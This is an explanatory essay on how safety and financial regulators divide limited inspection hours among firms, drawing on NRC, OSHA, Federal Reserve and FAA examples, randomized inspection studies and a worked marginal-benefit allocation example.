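# How regulators should set inspection intensity for fast-growing, complex, high-risk industries

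## What inspection intensity means and why regulators ration it

Inspection intensity is the amount of scrutiny a regulator gives a firm. It covers how often inspectors visit, how long they stay, how deeply they investigate and what they may demand to see. A safety regulator starts each year with a fixed number of staff and has to divide their time among the firms it oversees. Regulators of airlines, banks, nuclear plants, factories and mines all have to set inspection intensity, and nearly all of them have fewer staff hours than they could use.

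An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, spends about 1,481 hours a year on direct work after leave, holidays, training and administration, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Ten inspectors working those hours supply 14,810 hours a year, or about 740 for each of twenty firms. But early in 2026 the NRC's baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives however well it performs, took about 2,000 hours a year at each site, according to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. At that rate, the same ten people can cover seven sites, with about 800 hours left over. To give an eighth site the full 2,000 hours, they would have to spend less time at the other seven.

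Workplace safety inspectors are stretched far more thinly. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* cites a 2026 count by the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, of 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or more than 7,000 workplaces each. Federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace under their jurisdiction once. The supply of inspection hours can also change. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that an NRC commissioner told senators in 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

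### Words for checking on a firm

An inspection is an official's examination of a firm's premises, equipment, records or people at a particular time, usually against a written requirement. An audit is a more systematic check of whether a set of procedures or accounts meets a standard. Officials do some audits, but firms also audit themselves or hire others to do it. US offshore oil rules set a standard interval of three years between audits of an operator's safety management system, according to *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

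Aviation regulators use the word surveillance for the checks they continue to make after granting a licence. In the international definition, which Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, reprints in its glossary entry *surveillance*, the state uses inspections and audits to verify that licence holders still meet the requirements and work at the level of competence and safety it demands.

Supervision goes further, because supervisors can demand information that the public never sees and have significant discretion over what to examine and require. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article that considers supervision for companies training the most capable AI models, defines it by these two features. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, distinguishes supervision from regulation by the kind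 of information each uses. Regulation uses "hard" information, such as a bank's capital or its lines of business. Supervision can also use "soft" information that doesn't appear on a balance sheet, such as whether the bank's risk managers are sidelined in important decisions.

Off-site monitoring means reviewing reports and data without visiting the firm. It costs little per firm and can run all year, but it depends heavily on what the firm chooses or is obliged to send. The boundary with inspection has blurred now that inspectors can interview staff by video link and read internal documents in shared folders. The difference in practice is whether the official goes looking for something or reads what arrives.

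### What makes one inspection regime heavier than another

Frequency and hours per visit are the easiest parts of inspection intensity to count, and either can change without the other. In 2026 the NRC changed its engineering team inspection from yearly to once every three years. Each visit still takes 175 hours, so the annual average falls to about 58, which the NRC estimates frees 117 hours a year for other oversight. A 58-hour visit every year would have given the same average, with less thorough inspections but a shorter wait between them. A fault that appears at a random time goes undetected by inspectors for half the interval between visits on average, which is six months under a yearly schedule and eighteen under a three-yearly one, assuming they catch it at the next visit.

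Depth is how much inspectors examine during a visit. Each NRC inspection procedure sets a minimum and a maximum number of samples, a sample being one item or activity to check. In 2025 the agency told inspectors to complete the minimum, where they had previously aimed for a number in between, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This change would lower the chance of finding a problem even if the inspection schedule stayed the same. For example, if 5% of a plant's valves are faulty and inspectors pick *n* valves at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for ten valves and 64% for twenty.

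The depth of an inspection also depends on its method. Gilbert and colleagues sketch a five-level maturity scale for aviation regulators, with yes-or-no checklists and remote document audits at the bottom and on-site inspection of facilities and processes by experts at the third level.

Access covers what inspectors may see and whether the firm knows they are coming. The rule *145.B.305 Oversight programme* requires the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to include unannounced inspections in its programme for aircraft maintenance firms. A long visit with notice can reveal quite different things from a short visit without it.

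The remaining part of inspection intensity is dedication, meaning whether the same officials stay with one firm long enough to know it. British guidance on air operators, the CAA's *AMC2 ARO.GEN.305(b) Oversight programme*, calls for a named inspector for each certified organisation and several for the larger ones, though one inspector may oversee several companies. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant.

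A single decision can change several of these at once. Weaver wanted to keep the inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, but hold it every three years, take two people off the team and narrow its scope to the plant's corrective action programme. Comparing regimes by the number of visits would miss the changes to team size and scope.

### Risk, in total and per flight

Regulators who say they inspect according to risk usually define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. So does a workshop with a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. The two have the same risk under this definition, so a regulator that thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths has to add that judgement itself.

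Firm size complicates comparisons of risk because expected accidents depend on exposure as well as the accident rate. Exposure is the amount of hazardous activity over which accidents can happen, such as flights flown or hours worked. For example, a large airline might have 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per 5 million flights, while a small one has 20,000 flights a year and one serious accident per million. The small airline is five times as dangerous per flight, but the large one accounts for five times as much of the total risk, with 0.1 expected accidents a year against 0.02. A passenger choosing a ticket cares about the rate, but a chief inspector has to consider both the rate and the total, which rank these airlines in opposite order.

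Using data on the hours of Federal Reserve supervisors, Liberty Street Economics estimates that a bank twice the size of another, but otherwise similar, receives 62% more hours. If that relation holds across the range, hours grow roughly as assets to the power 0.7, so a bank ten times as large gets about five times the attention, or half as much per dollar of assets. Part of the reason may be economies of scale, since a bank with twice the assets does not need twice the staff either. Supervisors may still give big banks extra scrutiny because their failure would do more damage, but economies of scale could hide this in the estimate. Supervisors also spend more time on banks in worse condition. A bank rated 3 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 gets 66% more hours than one rated 1, about the same increase as for a doubling in size.

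### Three ways to arrange the work

The oldest arrangement is a fixed schedule for everyone. US law requires inspectors to examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Such a rule needs no estimate of risk, gives mine owners little to lobby over, and guarantees that no mine drops off the list because someone misjudged its risk. But it requires the same minimum number of inspections for the best-run underground mine as for the worst, and it doesn't ensure that there are enough inspectors to carry them out. *COVID-19* (2023), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that the mine safety agency had neither completed nor accurately reported its mandatory inspections. The AFL-CIO reported in 2026 that the agency still lacks the staff to meet the schedule, according to Common Dreams. Still, an auditor can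 count breaches of a fixed schedule, whereas a regulator with a flexible one can reduce inspections without ever missing a target.

Under risk-based oversight, regulators inspect firms or activities more when the expected harm is higher. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005), a review for the UK Treasury, describes inspections that were poorly matched to risk. Environmental inspectors visited one pet cemetery eight times a year. After criticism, their agency began to assess risk at waste sites, and its inspections there fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises but inspected only 60% of high-risk premises, in 35,000 inspections. At the same number of inspections per premises, covering the other 40% would have taken about 23,000 more, roughly a third of the number made at low-risk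 premises.

The amount of inspection then depends on the estimate of risk, so regulators tend to set a minimum in case that estimate is wrong. The CAA must complete its planned round of oversight of a maintenance firm within 24 months, and may extend that to 36 for a firm with a good enough record. For firms that manage aircraft airworthiness, the CAA's guidance, *AMC1 CAMO.B.305(d) Oversight programme*, still calls for at least one focused inspection in every 12 months of an extended cycle. For air operators, the CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(c) Oversight programme* lets inspection frequency vary with safety performance, provided that inspectors cover every aspect of the operation within the cycle. Gilbert and colleagues, whose survey includes the FAA's systems for planning surveillance, likewise treat risk-based methods as adding to ordinary compliance checks rather than replacing them.

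Under continuous supervision, officials follow one firm all year through frequent reports, regular meetings and occasional deep examinations on subjects they pick as they go, rather than through a round of scheduled visits. This suits firms whose condition can worsen between visits, and firms with no obvious moment of danger, such as a product launch, to inspect around. Supervisors can also fit their response to what they find. But in the Liberty Street Economics model, this discretion leads banks to take more risk than they would if supervisors could commit in advance to acting more harshly than will seem sensible when the time comes. Officials who spend years with one firm may also gradually come to serve its interests at the public's expense, a problem known as regulatory capture. Continuous supervision also needs many staff, so it is practical only where there are few firms and an accident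 at any of them would be very damaging.

Most serious regimes combine several kinds of inspection. An American nuclear plant has resident inspectors all year, the baseline inspections that every plant gets, and extra inspections if its performance slips.

### Four reasons for inspecting a firm more, all of them disputed

Growth is the most intuitive reason to inspect more. An airline that doubles its flights doubles its exposure to accidents, and it may be hiring and training faster than it can manage. But more flights do not by themselves make each flight riskier, and the banking figures suggest that supervisors do not increase their hours in proportion to a firm's size.

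Regulators draw different conclusions about inspection from new technology. FAA safety staff told Gilbert and colleagues that surveillance has to follow changes in operations and technology, and that the agency needs its own understanding of what is new. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* lists advances in technology as one of the reasons for its March 2026 decision to inspect less. Both positions can be right, because a novel aircraft brings failure modes that nobody has seen, while better equipment at an old plant may remove known ones.

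Under British rules, the CAA must take account of the complexity of a firm's activities, which is reasonable in principle. But when a firm is more complex, an inspector needs more hours and learns less from each one. Ten extra hours might be enough to settle whether a simple firm is safe, but might only give the inspector better questions to ask at a complex one.

The sharpest argument is over accident history. Liberty Street Economics concludes that it is nearly impossible to infer from a single bank failure whether the bank took too much risk or was unlucky, or whether its supervisors made mistakes. Long runs of lesser events are better evidence, and Weaver relies on them. Precursors (events that tend to come before serious accidents) and unplanned reactor shutdowns have both declined since 2000, while baseline inspection hours fell only slightly, from an estimated 2,165 per site a year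 to about 2,000. Weaver concludes that better performance warrants less oversight. But steady inspection may have helped produce the improvement, and the record cannot show how plants would have performed with fewer hours. Weaver leaves room to adjust the programme again if safety performance declines significantly.

### What inspection costs

The NRC bills plants $337 an hour for inspection, so 2,000 hours a year cost a site about $674,000. Each of the 95 operating reactors also pays an annual fee of $5.554 million, which helps fund the agency's other work, including research. Less than half of the hourly rate covers the pay and benefits of staff doing direct work; the rest is support and overhead. Overhead does not shrink when inspectors leave, and the NRC says the loss of direct staff is the main reason the rate rose from $318. Small inspectorates also have fewer inspections over which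 to spread their overhead. Hampton found that UK regulators inspecting between 2,000 and 10,000 businesses a year budgeted £7,600 per inspection, compared with £1,000 at those inspecting more than 25,000.

Inspections also take up firms' staff time, through document requests, interviews, walkthroughs and drills. The burden per employee is heavier for small firms. Hampton quotes a survey in which two-person businesses spent over six hours a month per employee on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50 staff. Inspection accounts for only part of those figures, which cover all regulation, but a visit that occupies one manager for a day takes up half the workforce of a two-person firm. A false alarm can also lead supervisors to intervene at a healthy bank, and more scrutiny of a sound firm creates more chances for false alarms.

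Giving some firms more attention can leave less for others. Liberty Street Economics estimates that large banks received 65% more attention from supervisors after the 2008 financial crisis, while small banks received 19% less. When banks in a Federal Reserve district become distressed, supervisors take the extra hours from small banks and keep their attention to large ones steady. Hampton proposed moving hours from needless inspections to advice, arguing that many small firms break rules they do not understand.

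Too little inspection also does harm, though the harm is harder to price. The NRC's 2026 changes, together with earlier savings and proposed cuts to security inspections, reduce baseline hours by 38%. For a site with a 2,000-hour baseline, that is 760 fewer hours a year, worth about $256,000 at the agency's rate. Morgan Lewis notes that the procedures the agency dropped had turned up few performance problems. But an NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, that inspectors had caught things the plants had missed, some of them significant for safety. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed Nilsen to Fukushima, the Japanese plant that melted down in 2011 after the operator's "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems for years. Fukushima is better evidence about who should inspect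 than about how many hours inspection should take.

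## Working out where an extra hour of inspection prevents the most harm

A regulator with a fixed number of hours can give one firm more only by giving another less. It should therefore compare the marginal benefit at each firm, meaning the harm that one more hour of inspection would prevent there. Suppose another hour at a refinery would prevent $900 of expected damage, and another hour at a warehouse $200. Moving an hour from the warehouse to the refinery prevents about $700 more damage with no extra inspection time. The next hour added at the refinery will probably prevent a little less than $900 of damage, because inspectors look first where they expect trouble. The next hour taken from the warehouse would have prevented a little more than $200, because its inspectors will already have dropped their least useful checks. The regulator can keep moving hours until the marginal benefits are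 equal, after which moving more would increase total expected damage.

The same rule works for any number of firms. If Bᵢ(hᵢ) is the harm prevented by spending hᵢ hours at firm i, the best split makes the slope of Bᵢ equal to a common value, λ, at every firm that gets any hours. A firm where even the first hour would prevent less than λ gets none. Economists call λ the shadow price of an hour, because it is the extra harm the regulator could prevent with one more hour. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, use this condition to model how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisors' time. Their model also weights each bank's benefit, because supervisors may care more about trouble at some banks than at others.

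### An example with three firms

Suppose the harm prevented at a firm is a√h, where h is hours of inspection and a varies between firms. The square root gives diminishing returns, since preventing twice the harm takes four times the hours. Suppose also that a is 30 for firm A, 20 for firm B and 10 for firm C, and that the regulator has 1,400 hours.

The marginal benefit of an hour is a/(2√h). For this to be equal everywhere, √h must be proportional to a, so hours must be proportional to a². The squares of 30, 20 and 10 are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1, so the 1,400 hours are split into 900, 400 and 100.

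| Firm | a | Hours, equal split | Harm prevented | Value of next hour | Hours, best split | Harm prevented | Value of next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 467 | 648 | 0.69 | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| B | 20 | 467 | 432 | 0.46 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 |
| C | 10 | 467 | 216 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1,400 | 1,296 | | 1,400 | 1,400 | |

The equal split prevents about 7% less harm than the best split. Putting all 1,400 hours into firm A would be much worse than either, preventing only 1,122 units. A rougher rule that sets hours in proportion to *a* gives the three firms 700, 467 and 233 hours and prevents 1,378 units, within 2% of the best. Near the best split, an extra hour prevents almost the same amount of harm at each firm, so small errors in the split barely reduce the total harm prevented.

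The example also shows when to hire more inspectors. At the best split, another hour of inspection prevents 0.5 units of harm. If preventing a unit of harm is worth $1,000, that hour is worth $500, which is more than the $337 an hour that the NRC charges for inspection. A regulator paying $337 an hour should keep adding hours until the next one is worth no more than $337, which in this example happens at about 3,080 hours.

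Real inspections fit the square-root formula only roughly. Under the formula, the first few minutes at any firm are extremely valuable, so every firm gets some time. In practice, an inspector has to prepare and travel before finding anything. The value of each extra hour can also rise before it falls. After five hours at a chemical works, an inspector may have learned little beyond where the records are, and stopping then would waste those hours. In such cases the regulator should compare whole visits rather than single hours.

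### Why the most dangerous firm may be a poor target

The number a combines how much harm a firm would do without inspection and how far inspection reduces that harm. Suppose firms A, B and C would cause 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 units of harm without inspection, and inspection reduces each firm's harm by √h percent. Then a is 30 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, as above.

Now suppose A responds only a third as well to inspection. Its managers may ignore what inspectors tell them, or the danger may come from something inspectors can't see or have no power to change. A is still by far the most dangerous of the three firms, but its a has fallen from 30 to 10, the same as C's. The best split becomes 233 hours for A, 933 for B and 233 for C, which prevents 917 units of harm. A regulator that kept sending A 900 hours because of its danger would prevent 800 units, less than the 864 it would prevent by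 giving all three firms equal hours.

When a dangerous firm responds poorly to inspection, regulators should not assume that the extra hours belong there. The firm still needs attention, but that may mean fines, a new rule or closure instead.

Regulators can also go wrong by measuring the wrong kind of success. US tax inspectors give a lot of weight to how easily they can prove wrongdoing, so they audit many people on low incomes who claim a tax credit, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post. Ten audits of very rich taxpayers might find nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. An office that judged its staff by the share of audits that found something would avoid those ten. A safety inspectorate that rewards staff for each violation they find would draw them towards faults that are easy to document, whether or not fixing them prevents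 much harm.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

All of this assumes that inspection prevents some harm, which is hard to show. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and a simple comparison between the two makes inspection look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit overstates the benefit, because a spike in injuries may have prompted the visit, and injury rates usually fall after a spike even without an inspection.

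California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which avoids both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Because the sample was small, the true effects could be as low as about 2% and 8%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

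The California study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' injury logs, because inspections do not change the incentive to file claims. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. After OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

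*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* fell slightly short of a clinical trial because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms to inspect. They built the comparison group themselves, matching firms on industry, region and number of employees. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The sample also covered only single-site California firms with at least ten employees.

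OSHA itself ran a larger lottery because it was short of inspectors. From 1999 to 2014, it drew up yearly lists of workplaces that had reported high injury rates. When a local office could not visit everyone on its list, software picked names at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these lotteries to estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction. In the appendix, they put the cost of each injury at about $53,500, including lost wages and medical care. By that estimate, an inspection is worth roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it costs OSHA.

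However, the figure of 2.4 depends on a correction for which workplaces were actually inspected. Four years after the lottery year, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces it picked, but also 28% of those it passed over, which had come up again on later lists. The raw difference in injuries between the two groups was only about 3.5%, and the researchers scaled it up to estimate the effect of an actual visit. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. That analysis does not adjust for the later visits and gives 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

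That lower figure is probably too low, because it counts workplaces that inspectors visited late as never visited. But the case for inspecting these workplaces holds even at 0.8 injuries, which at $53,500 each come to about $43,000, more than twelve times the $3,400 that Arnold Ventures gives as the cost of an inspection.

It is also consistent with the null result of a separate trial. The Department of Labor commissioned this evaluation of the same programme, with 2,520 worksites. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) found no statistically significant effect on injuries or violations. But they could rule out only a fall in injury rates of more than about 40%, so the trial would not have detected an effect of 9%.

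These studies compare an inspection with no inspection, and none of them varied the length of a visit. They can help regulators choose which workplaces to visit, but not how long each visit should last.

### Sending inspectors where they do the most good

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. OSHA could send inspectors where the most injuries are likely, or where an inspection would avert the most injuries. The second approach is closer to the equal-marginal-benefit rule.

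The researchers could predict injuries by studying workplaces that the lottery had not selected for inspection. Predicting how many injuries an inspection would prevent is harder, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one. For this they used a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which searches for the kinds of workplace where later injuries differed most between those the lottery selected and those it did not. The inputs included industry, location, working hours, past injuries and past inspections.

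To test a rule fairly, Johnson and colleagues trained their models on a random half of the workplaces and applied them to the other half. They then compared lottery winners with lottery losers among the workplaces the rule would have selected. The gap gave the average number of injuries averted by following that rule. They did this for 250 random splits and took the median result.

Targeting the workplaces with the largest estimated response to inspection would have averted 2.2 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did, according to study figures quoted by Conversable Economist. Targeting those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many, which is three-quarters of the improvement available from the best method. This rule needs no machine learning,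 and an inspector could explain it to a factory manager in one sentence.

OSHA had ranked workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, two years earlier. Conversable Economist attributes the gain from the simple rule to averaging across years, since a workplace with one bad year in twenty may have fixed the problem before an inspector arrives. Part of the gain may also come from counting injuries rather than injuries per worker, because a large site with a moderate rate can have many more injuries to prevent than a small site with a very high rate.

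Predicting injuries did almost as well as predicting the response to inspection, likely in part because the two go together. If an inspection cuts injuries by a similar percentage at most workplaces, it prevents the most injuries where injuries are most numerous. Injuries are also easier to predict. They are common enough that the researchers' model explained about 68% of the variation between workplaces. A workplace's response is harder to predict because it is the difference between its injuries with and without an inspection, and only one of those can be observed.

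Johnson and colleagues also checked what OSHA could have achieved with only the data it had at the time, by training the models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and testing them on the lists from 2007 to 2010. Assigning inspections by predicted injuries did at least as well as assigning them by predicted response, though the margin of error was too wide to show that either method was better. For injuries of this kind, a regulator therefore loses little by targeting expected harm. Danger and response to inspection may not go together elsewhere, as firm A illustrates.

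*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, estimates that using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade studied. The researchers value that gain at up to $850 million. The calculation counts only injuries averted at inspected workplaces and leaves out any deterrent effect on the rest. The researchers acknowledge that firms may object to a "black box" choosing whom to inspect.

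### Whether a firm twice the size should get twice the hours

If a firm of 2,000 workers were just like two separate firms of 1,000, it should get twice the inspection hours of one of them. Each half would need the same inspection as a separate firm, and an extra hour would then prevent as much harm at the large firm as at a small one.

Large firms usually share things between their parts, such as a maintenance system or a risk department, and an hour spent inspecting a shared system protects everyone who depends on it. This can raise or lower the number of hours a large firm should get. If 100 hours would reveal as much about the large firm as about the small one, a given number of hours prevents twice the harm at the large firm. Its a is then double, and in the square-root example it should get four times the hours. But a shared system also lets inspectors finish the important checks sooner.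 If there is little left to find after that, the large firm may need less than double the small firm's hours. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly returns fall off, which regulators need evidence to determine.

The evidence on how supervisors behave comes mostly from the Federal Reserve. The Liberty Street Economics estimate for bank size is an elasticity of about 0.7, meaning that a bank with 1% more assets tends to get 0.7% more supervisory hours. The same three economists, Eisenbach and colleagues, later published higher estimates, using hours worked between 1998 and 2014 at about 770 bank holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets. They put the elasticity slightly below 1, or at about 0.8 after allowing for a jump in attention at $10 billion in assets. Their estimate of the difference by risk rose much more. A bank rated 3 got about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank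 rated 1, compared with 1.66 times in the earlier work.

These figures describe what supervisors did, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a standard. Economies of scale in supervision can hide extra concern about large banks, and the hours alone don't show how much. Eisenbach and colleagues also think the importance supervisors give each bank results from law, guidance and negotiation with the banks, so it may not match society's interests.

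Regulators also can't measure the effect of inspection just by checking whether banks that got more hours did better. Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, and some of what worries them is missing from the data economists can see. When Eisenbach and colleagues made this simple comparison, hours appeared to have almost no effect on whether a bank later got into severe stress, which they define as failing or getting one of the two worst ratings.

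They therefore looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more. The largest banks in a district get more attention than banks of the same size that are not among the largest in their own districts. Supervisors are also less likely to examine a small, simple, healthy bank this year if they examined it last year, because the rules require only one examination every two years. All three gave broadly similar results.

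On average, doubling inspection hours at a bank cut its chance of severe stress the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. The reduction was about 8 points at banks rated 3 or worse and close to zero at banks rated 1, so here too the riskier banks responded most to extra hours. Doubling hours also appears to lower the chance of outright failure by about 1 percentage point, but only 0.5% of banks fail in an average year, so that estimate can't hold for a change as large as a doubling at a typical bank.

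The model also separates how easy large banks are to supervise from how much importance supervisors attach to them. A bank twice the size needs only about 43% to 69% more hours to keep the chance of distress the same, depending on the measure of distress. But supervisors behave as if distress at the larger bank were 2 to 2.6 times as bad. The two effects roughly cancel, so hours rise almost in proportion to size.

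Bank supervisors spend far more hours on banks in poor condition than on sound ones, but Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a regulator equally concerned about distress at banks of every rating would have shifted even more hours to the weak banks. That shift would have cut the average chance of severe stress by 0.17 percentage points, while ignoring ratings would have raised it by 0.39 points. By this measure, compared with ignoring ratings, supervisors' actual practice achieved about 70% of the benefit of responding fully to risk.

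Supervisors also departed from the rule in two other ways. The shadow price of an hour differed between Federal Reserve districts, so moving staff from the less stretched districts to the more stretched ones would have reduced distress without adding hours, though the average gain was modest. And when supervisors shifted their attention towards large banks after 2008, the chance of distress fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much worse a large failure is. Someone who thinks that one collapse on the scale of Lehman Brothers outweighs hundreds of small failures could accept every estimate and still approve of the shift. Eisenbach and colleagues don't judge it, and describe their work as an account of what supervisors did rather than what they ought to do.

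A rough calculation also supports hiring more supervisors overall. A 1% increase in the Federal Reserve's supervision budget would have cost $16 million in 2017. It would lower the average chance of bank failure by 0.012 percentage points and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. If two other banking agencies also had to expand by 1%, the total cost would be $47 million. The estimated savings depend on the failure result, the least certain of the three, but they would still exceed the cost if they were five times too high. Timing also mattered. If the Federal Reserve had employed as many supervisors in 2007 as it did in 2014, bank distress over the following years would have been about 10% lower.

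### What extra attention did to banks

A bank that gets more supervision might become safer only by lending less. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) tested this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* by matching the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size, complexity and business in other districts. The matched banks got less supervision because they were not among the largest in their own districts.

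Non-performing loans (loans on which the borrower has fallen behind) made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the banks that received more attention. Their earnings were also steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which protects a bank about as well as extra capital of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The difference in risk was widest during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The closely watched banks were no less profitable, and their lending did not grow significantly more slowly.

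Hirtle and colleagues cannot exclude other explanations. The largest bank in a district may face weaker competition or have a more valuable business to protect, and either could make its managers cautious. They also measured hours of supervision but could not measure its quality.

Even if extra attention caused the whole improvement, the hours might have done more good at other banks. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated taking the extra hours away from the top banks in each district and spreading them over the others. Average distress weighted by bank size barely changed, while distress at small banks and at risky ones fell considerably.

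### When the harm is too rare to count

All of these methods need data on many bad outcomes. Johnson and colleagues studied workplaces that averaged more than four serious injuries a year. Hirtle and colleagues studied bad loans and unsteady earnings because bank failures were too rare. Reactor meltdowns and airliner losses are far too rare for these methods to work.

If 100 plants each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, and heavier inspection halved that risk, the chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from 37% to 61%. A decade without a disaster is therefore quite likely either way. A regulator could assign half the plants to heavier inspection at random and compare the two groups, but it would have to run the experiment for around 900 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

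Counting lesser events, such as equipment faults or minor injuries, shows sooner whether inspections reduce those events. Inspections may well do so, but a regulator must still judge how far this lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because a nuclear plant with fewer minor injuries could be just as likely to melt down. For these firms, someone has to estimate a from engineering knowledge, experience elsewhere and argument, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

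In the three-firm example, if the regulator believes that A's a is 3 when it is really 30, it will give A about 25 of the 1,400 hours and prevent 30% less harm than it could have. If it believes that a is 300, it will give A nearly all the hours and prevent 16% less. Here, underestimating a for the most important firm reduces the harm prevented by about twice as much as overestimating it by the same factor. The regulator might not discover either error for decades.

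## Turning risk into an inspection schedule

Aviation regulators use rough judgements of risk to schedule who will inspect each airline, when, and what they will check, because they can't measure how much harm an hour of inspection prevents at each one. In the US, these judgements mostly change the order and content of the inspections in a two-year plan. In Europe, they can also change how long a full round of inspections takes.

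### From a fixed list to a risk assessment

From 1985, the FAA oversaw airlines mainly through its National Work Program Guidelines. Each year a committee of programme managers set a minimum list of inspections for field offices, such as checks of parked aircraft and of maintenance work. Inspectors planned additional inspections based on their own knowledge of the airline. During the 1990s, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these routine inspections missed serious problems, that inspectors had not carried out some critical ones, and that the FAA had no way of estimating where the risks were highest.

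The FAA reviewed its airline inspection system after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005). A task force recommended more systematic surveillance aimed at known risks. In 1998 the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) at the ten largest passenger airlines. ATOS inspectors examined how an airline's pilots, aircraft, maintenance and cabin safety worked together, and tried to correct the root causes of problems before they led to accidents.

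Risk-based oversight took more people than the old method. When four airlines moved to ATOS, their inspection teams grew from 73 people to 95. Most ATOS inspectors could work on only one airline, whereas the 73 had also covered other firms. The FAA could not staff ATOS for every airline, and by September 2005 ATOS covered only 16. Another 99 passenger airlines, which GAO called "non-legacy" and which carried about 200 million passengers in 2004, remained on the fixed list.

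In 2002, as a stopgap, the FAA added a risk assessment to the fixed list for these airlines. Each airline's principal inspectors met periodically, reviewed past findings using ATOS worksheets, and chose extra inspections where they saw risk. They could also replace an inspection on the fixed list with a more urgent one, which the FAA called retargeting.

### Why the fixed list still filled the calendar

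GAO counted 16,186 required inspections at the 25 largest non-legacy airlines in fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Of these, 77% came from the fixed list and 23% from the risk meetings. The meetings' share rose from 19% to 30% and then fell to 22%, so inspections did not shift steadily towards risk.

The FAA's rules explain much of this. Field offices had to complete the fixed list by the end of the year but could postpone inspections that came out of the risk meetings. Headquarters based the offices' budgets on the fixed list, so extra inspections had to be paid for from the same budget, though officials said they always approved requests to fund high-risk ones. Inspectors retargeted only 3% to 5% of the fixed list each year. In five of the 13 field offices GAO visited, managers and inspectors believed the list took priority over all but the most dangerous situations. At one airline, inspectors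 carried out about 400 inspections from the list in a year and none from a risk meeting.

FAA officials did not think the 77% was a bad result. They argued that an annual check of every safety-critical programme can uncover faults that have not yet caused trouble, whereas risk meetings do not ensure that inspectors will ever reach the areas nobody is worried about. GAO agreed that there should be no quota for risk-based inspections, but objected to guidance that discouraged inspectors from acting on the risks they had identified.

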